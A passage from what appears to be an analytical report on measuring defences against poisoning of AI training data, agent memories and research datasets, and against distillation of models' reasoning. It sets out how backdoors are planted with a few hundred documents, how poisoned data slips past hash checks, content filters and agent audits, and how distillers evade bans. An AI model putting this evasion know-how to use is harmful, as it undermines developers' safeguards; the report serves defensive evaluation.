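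4. Train models on the data admitted with the check and without it, and a third set on clean data. Each condition needs several random seeds. Where a full training run costs too much, the tester can resume from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

5. Measure backdoor success after the last stage of training. The model should see inputs with the trigger, inputs without it, and inputs with a similar but different trigger. The last two show whether the behaviour really depends on the planted trigger.

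6. Count the legitimate data lost, and measure how much worse the model is without it.

Suppose the luggage developer's tester plants 500 pictures by each route, and the check under test compares hashes and accepts only approved sources. The counts might look like this:

| Route | Planted | Admitted without the check | Admitted with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered after listing | 500 | 480 | 0 |
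| Edited before a snapshot | 500 | 470 | 470 |
| Trusted source | 500 | 490 | 490 |
| Compromised supplier | 500 | 485 | 485 |

The check rejects 480 of the 1,925 pictures that would otherwise have got into the training data, or 25%. If the tester had planted 1,700 pictures by altering listed files and 100 by each of the other routes, it would have rejected 85%. Because the overall rejection rate depends mostly on how she divided the pictures among the routes, and an attacker will use whichever route is open, she should report the rate for each route separately.

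The timing of the measurement in step 5 can change the result, because later training sometimes removes a backdoor. The main experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped after pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. An appendix reports that later training removed their pretraining backdoors, though only in smaller models and with supervised fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

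*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant a backdoor that survived every later stage of clean training. This happened with one of two poison designs, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models performed normally on standard tests and almost never showed the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. Testers therefore can't assume that later training will remove the effects of poisoned data that a provenance check misses, and they need to put the test model through the same training stages as the real model.

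The main drawback of a hash check can be the legitimate data lost in step 6. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners routinely resize, crop and re-encode images, and each of these changes the hash. The check would have discarded 1.8 million images, 62% of those still online, even though the researchers had found no deliberate poisoning in the dataset.

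So many false alarms also make the list of rejected files nearly useless for spotting an attack, since 500 planted pictures of knives would be 0.03% of it. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values, would tolerate resizing. But attackers can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing would not meaningfully prevent the attack. A maintainer could avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves, if this were possible given storage costs, privacy and copyright.

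### Why a 99% rejection rate may not protect

If an attacker puts 25,000 poisoned documents where a developer will collect them, and a check rejects 99% of them, the other 250 get into the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, at every model size they tested. For their largest model, those documents amounted to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

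In general, if the attacker places n documents and the check rejects a share r of them, the number admitted is

n × (1 − r)

If the backdoor needs T documents, the check prevents it only when fewer than T pass, so the rejection rate r must be greater than 1 − T/n. The required rate therefore depends on n, the number of documents the attacker can place. The last column uses 100 documents, and the backdoor failed with that many.

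| Documents placed | Admitted if the check rejects 99% | Rejection rate needed to admit only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

On these results, the same check stops an attacker who places 10,000 documents and does nothing against one who places 25,000.

The largest models in the experiment saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Rejection rates looked more reassuring when researchers assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length, so admitting 250 would hardly have mattered.

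This conflicts with a suggestion from NSA, CISA and FBI to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden commands to its tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, but not their share of the data. In some fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean data even strengthened the poison. The advice has some support. *Homeopathic Learning* cites earlier work on preference data in which poisoning less than about 5% failed to produce a universal backdoor, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data alone slowly weakened their backdoor. Still, a developer shouldn't count on dilution to neutralize poisoned data that passes a provenance check.

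The number of poisoned examples needed varies by attack and is not always 250. None of the *SilentCall* backdoors took hold with fewer than 750, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the random seed decided whether a given run worked. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests gave a success rate above 90%. A tester therefore has to find T for the backdoor in the owner's claim by training on several amounts of poison.

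The formula also assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be rejected, which is rarely true of provenance checks. Suppose 99% of the files in a list have hashes. The check will catch every altered file that has a hash, but no others. A tester who alters files at random will measure a rejection rate of about 99%. An attacker who reads the list will buy only domains whose files have no hash, and all 250 files he places there will get in.

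### When a check raises the cost enough

A check that lets some poison through can still help if each document is expensive to place. If one costs c dollars, and the check rejects documents at random, the attacker pays on average

T × c / (1 − r)

for a working backdoor. A 99% rejection rate multiplies the cost by 100. If T is 250 and a document costs one cent, because a program writes it and posts it on a free site, the price goes from $2.50 to $250. Hardly anyone capable of the attack would be put off. If each document costs $20, because the attacker has to do real work for a data contractor under a verified name, the price goes from $5,000 to $500,000.

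Existing filters give an idea of how little a cheap route may cost. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed web pages carrying injected comments through three cleaning stages, which 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of them survived. If each figure is a share of the pages that reached that stage, about 5.5% survived all three, and an attacker would need some 4,600 pages to get 250 through. These filters judge the text and not its origin, but the same arithmetic applies. ("What experiments have found about provenance checks" turns to trials of the checks themselves.)

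A check can also limit the attacker's supply of domains or accounts. An expired domain is useful only if it hosts images with suitable captions, and the number of such domains is limited. Requiring contributors to prove their identity limits the number of accounts. If a rejected record leads to an investigation, an attacker who would have 24,750 documents rejected while getting 250 accepted will probably not finish.

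A complete hash check on a fixed list of images raises the cost of an attack by blocking the cheapest route, which is to buy domains that host some of the images. At 0.15 cents an image, an attacker could have controlled 250 images in LAION-400M for about 38 cents, assuming any images would do and domains were sold in such small portions. With every image hashed, this route no longer works, however much the attacker spends. If the next cheapest route is to submit 250 labelled pictures through a contractor at $4 each, the attack now costs $1,000, which is the figure to compare with the backdoor's value to the attacker. To find that figure, the tester has to price the routes that the check leaves open.

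## What experiments have found about provenance checks

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) nearly eliminated a poisoning attack by having AI agents audit each dataset before using it. The agents were language models that search for data, analyse it and write up what they find. The attacker copied a public dataset, altered it to support a false conclusion, added a misleading description and uploaded the result to a site where scientists share data, without changing the agents' training data.

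### Research agents that audit their data

The researchers chose five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made two poisoned datasets for each. One version led agents to reject a finding that the original data supported, and the other led them to exaggerate it. One researcher poisoned the data, and another independently wrote the agents' instructions. The team tested three agents: Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7.

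With no defence, the attack succeeded fully in 49.6% of 450 runs, and the agents flagged the poisoned data in 6.0%. Instructions demanding critical analysis cut the share of reports with a poisoned conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%, but the agents still rarely noticed the poison. Part of the drop came from agents that never downloaded the dataset, so an attacker might regain some success by making the dataset easier to find.

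The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs, 150 for each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agent got a one-sentence request to research the topic. The second condition added a persona, a description of an honest, critical and statistically rigorous scientist. The third kept the persona and added a "provenance audit". In this audit, the agent looked for credible papers that used the dataset, checked signs of popularity such as downloads, looked for statistical anomalies, compared the dataset with related ones, and considered whether someone had manipulated it.

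| Share of runs | Baseline | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Attack succeeded fully or partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

An attack fully succeeded if the false result reached the agent's report with no caveat and no sign that the agent had noticed anything wrong. This happened in 16.7% of runs with the persona and in none with the audit. An attack partially succeeded if the false result appeared beside a caveat, or if the agent noticed a fault but blamed it on honest error. If the agent recognised the manipulation, the run counted as a failed attack even if the agent had used the data. This helps explain why 40% of audited runs used the poisoned data but only 8.7% counted as successful attacks.

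The third condition included the persona as well as the audit, so the audit's own effect is the fall from 55.3% to 8.7%, or 47 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that fall is about 38 to 56 points, and zero full successes in 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. The real uncertainty is greater, because there were only ten poisoned datasets and runs on the same dataset tend to turn out alike.

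A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs, and a researcher checked a tenth of them. Their agreement was 0.758 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good enough to trust a fall of 47 points. But the check covered only about 45 runs across all three conditions, too few to rule out that the model erred more often on audited reports.

The audit also advised against using three legitimate datasets, a false-positive rate of 2.0% according to Gyevnár and colleagues. All three contained real statistical oddities. Combining the three agents would catch more poison, because at least one of them flagged it in 96% of audited cases. However, the combined false-positive rate would be about 6% if their false alarms were independent.

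Despite its name, the audit is only partly a provenance check, and it verified no hashes or signatures. The best predictors of whether an agent would rate a dataset as high risk were the comparison with related datasets and the search for anomalies, both of which examine the data's contents. Citations and popularity, which relate more to origin, were weaker predictors. This ranking describes only how the agents combined their own scores. The researchers did not repeat the audit with one part removed, so nobody knows how well the checks on origin would work alone.

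The attacker did not adapt to the audit either. The researchers changed only the agents' instructions, so the poison came from people who had no audit to get past. An attacker who knew about the audit could avoid impossible values and suspiciously even distributions, then upload several false datasets that agree with one another. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that popularity is easy to fake, because three of the four sites they used count downloads by a dataset's own owner. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for systems that look up documents, cites an attack called "consistency collusion" that got past 70.3% of audits by several agents. The audit is therefore promising against careless poisoning, but its success rate against an adapted attack is unknown.

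### When the label is right and the content is false

A provenance check can identify a source correctly and still be little help in determining which information is reliable. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) examines this problem in Aegis, a program that stores an AI agent's memories and retrieves the relevant ones when a user asks a question. Aegis labels memories from conversations with the user as trusted and those from web pages or tool output as untrusted.

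The poisoned memories contained ordinary false statements. For example, if the user had 20 playlists, the attacker added a short conversation in which the assistant said there were 15. Karunanidhi wrote 360 such memories, three for each of 120 questions, which made up 1.2% of the stored memories. The agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

Aegis screens the text of every new memory and caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in one standard test. It rejected none of the 360 false memories. The false sentence about playlists reads like a true one, so a filter could reject it only by comparing its number with the correct one.

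That left the trust labels. Aegis ranks memories by a score that includes

w × similarity + t × trust

where similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for an ordinary conversation and 0 for an untrusted source. If the poison matches the question better than the true memory by an amount d, and the other terms in the score are equal, the true memory ranks higher only when

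d < 0.7 × t / w

Aegis's default settings, t = 0.15 and w = 0.60, let the labels offset a difference of at most 0.175. The poison, which reused the wording of the question, had an advantage of 0.32. Although every label was correct, accuracy with the labels was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from 30.0% without them.

Karunanidhi then raised t to 0.35 and lowered w to 0.45, which increased the limit to 0.544, and tried the new setting on three sets of memories.

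| Memories marked untrusted | Accuracy ignoring labels | Accuracy with the stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| The poison only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The poison and many harmless, irrelevant memories | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The true answers, with no poison present | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The second row shows that the labels can help even when most untrusted memories are harmless. It also overstates their benefit, because the stronger setting removed irrelevant memories that might have distracted the agent. In the third row, the information the user needs comes from an untrusted source, and the agent did not retrieve the true answer to any question. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7, or 0.47, while an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly scores only 0.45. In a long history of related conversations, enough trusted memories score above 0.45 to leave no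 room for untrusted ones.

An attack success rate would not reveal this failure. An attacker who uses untrusted sources will have no success against a memory that retrieves nothing untrusted, or against one that retrieves nothing at all. Testers need to report how often the system still performs its task, both with and without an attack. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of answers that come from untrusted sources. If that share were 10%, the stronger setting would lower accuracy by about 8 points when nobody was attacking and raise it by about 13 points during the attack in the first row. Whether the stronger setting is worth using depends on how often attacks happen.

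False alarms in screening can do similar damage. Two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, while the full Aegis screening flagged 3.5%. An agent whose memory rejected such sentences at the higher rate would have trouble remembering information about its own security settings.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores. A cap would keep poisoned memories from filling the results, and reserving some places for untrusted sources would keep their genuine information from disappearing. He has not built or tested this. The tests he did run covered only his own system, though he has little reason to invent a failure in his own product's default settings.

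The attacker in these tests knew the likely questions but did not revise the poison to make it rank higher, so a more persistent attacker could do more harm. The tests also did not cover attacks that change a label. Karunanidhi cites Louck, who argues that attackers can get false information relabelled, for instance by having the agent summarise a web page and store the summary as its own. A label that follows the information through every summary would be much harder to remove than one attached only to the latest copy.

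### Poison with nothing to see in the text

Draganov and colleagues poisoned training data in a way that survived 11 defences applied to the data. They had a language model answer about 52,000 general questions briefly, under a hidden instruction to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or hinted at it. The remaining data looked like a set of short answers, such as "A software intermediary" in response to "Explain what an API is." Models trained on it began naming the target as their favourite country or president, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

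Ten of the 11 defences examined the text or numerical representations of it, and the other was a control that deleted a tenth of the samples at random. Some of the ten looked for unusual words, and others grouped similar samples or had a language model judge each one. The strongest versions were given exact details of how the attack worked and which target it promoted. In the main comparison, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, roughly the rate for clean ones.

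Paraphrasing every answer with another model cut the attack's success rate by more than a third compared with random deletion, a larger effect than the researchers' phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. Across four targets, the two student models named the exact target 58% of the time after random deletion, 51% after filtering by the fully informed judge, and 36% after paraphrasing. A classifier trained on samples of the poison cut the success rate to zero for one target but failed against the other three.

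These tests show the limits of content filtering, but they did not test provenance checks. Hashes and signatures would not have helped, because the answers were already poisoned when the model wrote them. Recording which model wrote them would not have been enough either, because the same model produced the clean and poisoned datasets from the same questions, and the only difference was the hidden instruction.

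A useful record would therefore have to include the complete instructions given to the model. Training data often leaves these out. In *Defense via Consensus* (2026), which studies a defence against this kind of hidden transfer, each saved training example contained the user's prompt and the answer, but not the instruction that had shaped the answer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, list three ways to put a hidden bias into a model's output: instructions, further training, and steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it writes. A record that covered all three would need:

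- a hash of the exact model, including any further training
- every instruction and question given to it
- any steering applied while it wrote
- the sampling settings, and any filtering or rewriting afterwards

Even a complete, signed record is only a claim by the supplier. The developer could generate the answers itself, using a model it trusts. It could also ask the company that ran the model to sign the record, so that a dishonest supplier would need that company's help to falsify it. Both suggestions are inferences from how the attack works, and none of the three studies tested them. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model, but they did not test provenance.

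They found that the strength of this attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A provenance check that excluded only some dishonest suppliers might therefore weaken the attack. Provenance checks are less promising against the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which needed about 250 documents however much clean data there was.

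### Comparing the three experiments

| Experiment | What the attacker poisoned | What the check could see | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and colleagues | Datasets that agents look up | Contents, related datasets, citations and popularity | No |
| Karunanidhi | An agent's stored memories | How each memory arrived, and its text | Matched the questions, but did not tune the poison against the defence |
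| Draganov and colleagues | Examples used to train a model | The text of the examples, but not how anyone made them | Partly |

Draganov and colleagues only partly adapted their attack to the defences they tested. They removed suspicious samples with GPT-5.1-mini before using the same model as a defence, so the attack had in effect already adapted to that judge, but they did not tune it against the other defences. This weakens their conclusion less than a lack of adaptation weakens the other two, because an attack that gets past a defence without adapting to it still shows that the defence can be beaten.

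The three success rates also measure harms that aren't comparable: a false statement in a report, a wrong answer about playlists and model output expressing love for the United Kingdom. The table therefore can't be used to rank the defences, but the best result did come from a check that could compare the data with outside evidence.

### Preventing an attack or tracing it

Two studies of other attacks suggest when provenance information can prevent harm. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) tested models that make decisions from structured records in which an attacker changes the comments but not the facts. A gate that relied on provenance blocked all 300 replayed attacks across six models. On one of those models, prompt-based defences blocked only 41 to 57%, and they lost about half their protection when the attacker adapted. Rewording the comments cannot defeat the gate, because its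 decision never depends on the attacker's wording.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) built labels for the origin of each piece of text into a language model, to stop it from following instructions hidden in documents. Two attacks optimised against the model succeeded about half the time without the defence, and 1.4% and 0.9% of the time with it. Both used existing methods, so an attack designed to defeat the labels might succeed more often.

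Neither study involved training data, and none of the three main experiments trained models with and without a provenance check, so the following conclusions about training sets are inferences. A provenance check should lower attack success if attackers cannot obtain an accepted origin within their budget and the developer discards whatever fails the check. Checking every image against a hash of the original and discarding mismatches meets both conditions against someone who buys a lapsed domain. Giving doubtful data less weight may not be enough, as the default settings in Aegis show. Discarding it is practical only if the developer can get the same information from an accepted source.

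If poisoned data comes from an accepted source, a provenance check does not make the attack less likely to succeed. It can help only afterwards, by letting the developer find everything the source supplied.

Provenance records are more useful for recovering from an attack when false data can be removed easily and without losing true data. Karunanidhi recorded an identifier for every planted memory and could return the memory store exactly to its earlier state. He knew which memories were false, whereas a real owner might have to delete everything from the suspect source, true or not. Deleting training records does not undo what a model has already learned from them, so the developer may have to go back to an earlier version and train it again.

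Tracing also depends on someone noticing the problem. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, a language-model judge found something wrong in every test of the simpler attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The judge did substantially worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. A developer with perfect records of where its data came from might therefore never have a reason to check them.

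## Measuring the effect on real attackers after deployment

A control's effect is harder to measure after deployment than in testing, where testers decide when to attack and know how each attack ended. Real attackers choose their own time and method, most of them hide, and those who succeed have no reason to report it. The control's owner sees only some of the attacks and has to estimate how many more there would have been without the control.

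### Before and after, in stages, or by lot

The easiest design is a before-and-after comparison. The owner counts successful attacks for a while, switches the control on and counts again, so the result also reflects anything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose the email firm suffers an average of four extraction campaigns a month, varying by chance. After a month with eight, its owner introduces a limit, and the next month brings four. The count has halved, but the firm should have expected four without the limit. Owners tend to install controls after bad months, so this error, known as regression to the mean, usually makes the control look more effective than it is. Counting for a year beforehand reduces the error. A long count doesn't help if the counting method changes the day the control is switched on, which happens whenever a new control comes with a new detector.

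In a staged introduction, the control reaches some customers earlier than others, and the owner compares the two groups over the same period. The estimated effect is

(change in the covered group) − (change in the uncovered group)

A busy season or a price rise that affects both groups equally cancels out. Attackers who move from one group to the other do not. Suppose the firm limits its European accounts first, and 40 campaigns that would have used them go through American accounts instead:

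| Campaigns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| European accounts, limited | 100 | 60 |
| American accounts, not yet limited | 100 | 140 |

The formula gives −40 − 40 = −80, or 80 campaigns prevented. The true number is zero, since there were 200 campaigns in each period. The comparison double-counts every attacker who moved, once as a loss in Europe and once as a gain in America.

If the owner randomly assigns which accounts get the control, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. But attackers can still shift their work between the groups. Suppose the rival with 50 accounts needs 20,000 answers, and 25 of those accounts are randomly limited to 100 answers a day while the rest keep a limit of 1,000. The rival can get 2,500 answers from the limited accounts and 700 from each of the others. Comparing the accounts would suggest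 that the limit cut extraction by 86%, even though the rival got all 20,000 answers in one day.

The firm could avoid this by randomly assigning attackers instead of accounts, if it could tell which accounts belong together. But a large provider might have too few attackers for such a trial. If it faces six, there are 20 ways to split them into two equal groups, so even if the three subject to the security control all did worse than the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. The provider would also have to leave three known attackers alone during the trial.

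### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Random assignment is much easier when the control acts on potential victims, who have no wish to get round it. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and the usual control is to train staff to recognise them. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested the annual security awareness course and embedded training, which gives people a lesson when they fall for a simulated phishing email. Over eight months, in 2023 according to TechSpot, they sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health.

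Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that the training reduced phishing rates by just 1.7%. If that means percentage points, 17 fewer employees in every thousand would fall for a given lure. KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) reports that some trained employees were more likely to click than untrained ones. According to HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, the researchers concluded that organisations shouldn't expect substantial protection from training as they now commonly run it.

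Only a large trial could have measured so small an effect. If 10% of untrained employees click, a trial needs about 4,500 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.7 percentage points. A hospital that trained 200 people and compared them with 200 others would learn almost nothing about an effect this small. If it instead compared clicks before and after training, the rate could easily fall by much more than 1.7 points because the second set of lures was less convincing, and the hospital could mistake that fall for an effect of the training.

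The evidence on the annual course comes from a weaker design, which compares people by when they last took it. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between having recently taken the course and falling for the lures, and Mirian told KPBS that people who had just taken it clicked as readily as those who had taken it up to a year before. Unless the dates were assigned at random, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how long they had been employed. To hide a real benefit, though, such a difference would have had to cancel it almost exactly, which is unlikely.

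The embedded training would have passed a conformance test, since the lessons appeared on the screen. But HR Dive reports that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on them, and a third closed the page without engaging with the material. An evaluator should still compare everyone who was offered the control with everyone who wasn't, because random assignment doesn't make the people who chose to use it comparable to the group that wasn't offered it. Suppose an untrained group clicks 10% of the time. In the trained group, the quarter who read the lesson click 5% of the time and the rest click 11% of the time. The readers click half as often as the untrained group, but they may simply be careful people who would have clicked less anyway. The trained group as a whole clicks 9.5% of the time, half a percentage point less than the untrained group.

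The trial measured clicks on emails the researchers wrote. Criminals who knew what the lessons taught might have gotten more clicks, so even the small benefit applies only to attacks like the simulated ones.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

No provider has published a trial like this for model extraction. The most prominent result from a live system is a before-and-after claim by Anthropic, which wrote on 12 October 2026 that, on early evidence, its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes the same result as reasoning tokens extracted being "10 to 100 times lower". This range is wider than it sounds, because a 90% reduction leaves attackers with ten times as much data as a 99% reduction.

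KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic restricted how records of Claude's reasoning can move between accounts and models, trained two classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and began linking signals across accounts to ban whole networks. Internal and external teams attacked the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the bypasses they found. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began.

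That number of bans counts how often the control acted and shows little about the harm. If an attacker keeps 1,000 accounts running around the clock, and each lasts two hours before it is banned and immediately replaced, the attacker loses 12,000 accounts a day. Thirty thousand bans could therefore come from two and a half days of a single uninterrupted operation, or from 30,000 accounts that nobody replaced.

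KultureGeek reports that some legitimate developers had to adapt their integrations to the new handling of reasoning, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block before an answer. The charge makes repeated probing expensive, but honest customers also pay it when the filters flag them by mistake. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, but if attacks are rare, most flagged requests could still come from honest customers.

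The Tribune reports that Anthropic also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens in traffic from malicious networks. Some of these networks mix extraction with unrelated customers' requests, so some of the refused traffic probably came from people who only wanted to use Claude.

### What the 90 to 99% could hide

Anthropic can count only the extraction that it detects. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, accordingly writes of a fall in "suspected" extraction. Let d₀ be the share of extraction the company detected before the change and d₁ the share it detects now. If it reports a fall of R, the true fall is

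1 − (1 − R) × d₀/d₁

Suppose attackers extracted half as much as before but hid it better, so the share Anthropic detected dropped from 80% to 8%. Of every 100 units extracted earlier, Anthropic would have detected 80. Of the 50 extracted now, it would detect 4, and it would report a fall of 95%. Better detection would make the reported fall too small. If the detected share rose from 20% to 80% while extraction fell by 95%, Anthropic would detect 20 units before and 4 after, and would report a fall of only 80%.

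By the same formula, if attacks had not fallen at all, a reported fall of 90% would require the share of attacks detected to have dropped to a tenth of what it was, and a reported fall of 99% would require a drop to a hundredth. Drops that large seem unlikely at a company that had just improved its detectors. If the detected share had halved, a reported fall of 90% would still mean a true fall of 80%.

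A larger distortion is possible if the same classifiers both block and count extraction. They would block the extraction they recognise and fail to count the extraction they miss, so the number of tokens known to have been extracted would fall almost to zero however much was actually extracted. Anthropic could rule this out by counting with a method that isn't used for blocking.

The choice of baseline also matters. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that distillation activity on OpenAI's platform increased significantly over the summer of 2026. If Claude had a similar peak and Anthropic measured from it, part of the fall would have happened without any safeguards. The US government also made public accusations in September, after which some attackers may have reduced their activity for a while. And because the account bans, the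 classifiers and the charge for blocked requests were introduced within weeks of each other, a before-and-after figure can't show which of them reduced attacks.

According to KultureGeek, one restriction on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 applied only to API accounts created since 31 August. This staged introduction could have supported a better comparison, with older accounts as the group not covered. If extraction had fallen sharply through new accounts and stayed level through old ones, the restriction would have been the likely cause. If it had risen through old accounts, attackers would probably have been switching to them, perhaps by buying them.

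Attackers also had little time to adapt, because Anthropic published its figures six weeks after that restriction began. If no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker had yet tried the new safeguards, the figure describes attackers still using methods designed for the old ones. An adapted attack could reverse part of the fall even if Anthropic changed nothing, and only monthly figures would reveal it.

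The figure measures how many tokens were taken, not what a student model learned from them, although Anthropic's summary of its post claims a cut in "the rate of distillation". In the company's experiment with software bugs, described earlier, removing the full reasoning but keeping the summaries lowered the student's score by less than nine points. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the full reasoning matters more. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's students generally did better on cybersecurity tests after learning from exact reasoning than from summaries, and that the advantage persisted after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found the gap closing in mathematics, so the value of the full reasoning may depend on the skill.

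The student's ability also does not fall in proportion to the data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary sharply between capabilities, and that a laboratory without its own training pipeline for a skill can gain a lot from a quick distillation. The largest campaign Anthropic disclosed in February had over 13 million exchanges. A 99% cut would leave about 130,000, nearly as many as in the smallest campaign, which Anthropic still thought serious enough to name.

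Given these gaps, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that attackers using familiar methods probably extracted much less of Claude's reasoning in the autumn of 2026. The extraction that Anthropic can recognise fell by a large factor, and detection would have to have become ten times worse to explain the fall. Some outside evidence also supports this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes independent researchers who extracted reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, reported the flaws, and afterwards could not repeat their attacks. They retried the same attacks, so their failure shows only that those particular flaws were fixed. It is still unknown how much less capable the attackers' models became, or whether any attackers gave up.

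### Where blocked attackers go

A fall in attacks on one platform reduces total harm only if the attackers don't make up the difference elsewhere. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, describes how readily attackers move. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

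According to the agencies, attackers can reach the same models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that hide the user's identity, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocks one route, the attackers' software automatically switches to another. Just Security reports that attackers replace banned accounts within hours.

If a control cuts extraction on one platform by R, and the attackers recover a share m of the lost data elsewhere, the net reduction is

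R × (1 − m)

With R at 95% and m at 60%, it is 38%. Nobody has published an estimate of m. It may not be close to 1, because the agencies say that attackers try to distil the best capabilities of each American model, and a rival's answers may be a poor replacement for Claude's on the tasks where Claude is strongest. But according to the advisory, Moonshot had already collected data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and a company with working access to all four can switch between them quickly.

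Attackers also test the answers they receive. The agencies mention "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting defensive countermeasures, which complicates their recommendation that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An attacker who notices the alteration will leave, and the provider's count of harvested tokens will drop as if the defence had stopped the theft. If the attacker doesn't notice, the count will stay the same even though the data has lost much of its value. A provider that alters its answers therefore needs to measure what a student model learns from the altered answers.

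Some displacement produces no suspicious traffic. Anthropic reported purchases of saved conversation logs, which can replace thousands of extraction queries without adding to any provider's count. Logs collected before a control existed also keep much of their value, so a laboratory that already has millions of exchanges can still use them after new extraction falls.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure of 30 September 2026 supports fewer conclusions than Anthropic's report because it contains no comparison. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. It then found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by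 28 July.

The busiest two days come to about four requests per user, far below any workable rate limit. These requests include failed attempts. Tom's Hardware quotes OpenAI's statement that the requests were "not necessarily successful" and notes that the company didn't say how many were. If one in a hundred worked, the attackers got 160 pieces of reasoning in those two days, and if half did, they got 8,000. Similarly, "fully disrupted" can mean only that the activity OpenAI had learned to recognise ended.

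OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but isn't sure that all the operators belonged together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for the attribution in the company's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". The attribution matters because measuring displacement requires knowing whether an attacker who disappears from one provider is the same one who appears at another. Anthropic's restriction of 31 August at least can't have displaced the July campaign, because the campaign came first.

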